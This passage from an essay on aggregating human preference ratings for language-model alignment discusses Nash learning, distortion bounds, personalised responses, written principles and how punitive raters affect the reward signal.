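A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in comparisons. Ordinary training with a reward model does worse, though its distortion can't exceed the square of the limit (1.89 in this case) when there is no restriction on how far training can move the language model. In the example with the police, Nash learning would choose the mild reply, which beats both others. But with the original ten raters it would choose the harsh one, which wins 55%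 of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with b once developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later traced this to a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model gives before training. Without the mismatch, ordinary training comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. A developer worried about punitive ratings therefore has a reason to collect ratings on its current model's replies rather than an old model's.

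The limit exists because comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a small minority cares intensely about one reply and a majority slightly prefers all the others, in proportions that make every comparison come out 50–50. The minority's reply has the highest average utility, but nobody could tell that from the data. If that reply exposes a cheat, some people will be glad that training can't single it out. Average utility includes a rater's pleasure at seeing the cheat exposed, but it leaves out the harm to him unless he is one of the raters.

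One comparison from each person can't distinguish the original ten raters from ten identical raters who each choose the harsh reply with probability 0.55. But if each rater judges the same pair twice, independently, the original ten choose the harsh reply both times in 35.5% of cases, compared with 30% for the identical raters. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the different types of rater.

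It would also help to ask raters which replies they find acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that choosing one winner per prompt can discard other replies that most participants also accepted. A forced choice does not distinguish a rater who slightly prefers the harsh reply but would accept the mild one from a rater who finds the mild one intolerable.

### Different severity for different users

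Developers could also let a model answer different people differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, so models should learn what each user wants. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a version for groups. Their algorithm gives different mixes of replies to users in different groups, which may overlap, and it needs only one comparison per person. It achieves Gölz and colleagues' limit on distortion for every group at once, as well as for the population as a whole. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

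Personalised severity would suit the Gusii and Tsimane users in the earlier example, whose societies differ in how readily they punish. But advice about punishment affects people other than the user. If a vengeful user asks what to do about a colleague, a model that has learned his preferences will help him take revenge, and the colleague has no say. Personalised severity is easier to defend when a user asks how to judge his own conduct.

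### Written principles

Written principles seem to avoid the problem of combining ratings, since the developer sets the standard and an AI model uses it to compare replies. Kundu and colleagues compared long and short standards. For each comparison, they drew a principle at random and recorded the probability the AI judge assigned to each reply. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot trained only to do what is best for humanity almost as harmless as one trained on more conventional principles. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

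The researchers acknowledge that the short version leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. "Do what's best for humanity" doesn't settle whether the man with the motorbike should be exposed. If the AI judge gives the harsh reply a probability of 0.55, the reward model receives the same signal as it did from the ten raters, but there are no raters to question. A specific principle, such as "don't urge public exposure of someone who is willing to repair the harm", makes the choice of severity visible. It also gives that choice to whoever writes the principle, and Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance can impose a narrow set of values.

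A company could have a public panel write the principles instead. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that collective constitutional AI, an existing process for doing this, offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the task as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. The outcome would again depend on the voting rule. Suppose a panel that is 30% punitive has to choose ten principles about wrongdoing. If every member votes for ten and the most popular win, the other 70% can fill all ten places. A proportional rule would give the punitive members three. If the developer then draws one principle at random for each comparison, and each punitive principle favours the harsh reply while the others favour the mild one, the harsh reply wins 30% of the time, the same result as one vote per rater.

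Still, principles have an advantage over ratings, because a reward gap of 0.20 contains no claim that people can dispute. A panel can debate a written principle about exposure before anyone trains a model on it, and critics can quote it afterwards.

### Strong conviction and excessive punitiveness

The main objection to these rules is that they all treat an excessive desire to punish the same way as a justified strong conviction. Suppose the user is a factory manager who has hidden a machine fault that could sever a worker's hand. One reply urges him to tell the staff and the safety inspector today. The other helps him plan a quiet repair next month. Of ten raters, the three who have worked with such machines choose the first reply 90% of the time, and the other seven choose it 40% of the time.

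The numbers are the same as in the motorbike case, so each rule gives the same answer as it did there. This time, pooling produces the result favored by the three people who understand the danger, and the median does not. A developer who had adopted the median to stop vindictive raters from deciding the result would have stopped these three as well. The rules can't distinguish the two cases because they use only the raters' choices, and the cases differ in the reasons for those choices.

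Diagnostic questions would help a little. The three raters are probably retributive if they also want a penalty that the offender never learns of, and probably not if they no longer want a penalty once the machine is safe. But many people believe on reflection that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and no aggregation rule can show that they are mistaken.

A developer therefore needs a baseline from outside the ratings to call them excessive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't optimise for society's preferences. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of the public prefer the harsh reply to the confession, while 55% of the raters' choices favoured it. Judged against public opinion, the raters' log-odds are 0.40 too high, and the developer can subtract that amount from the reward gap. If the survey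 had found 60%, the same correction would make the model harsher. Developers who wouldn't accept that result aren't treating public opinion as the standard, and should say which baseline they are using instead.
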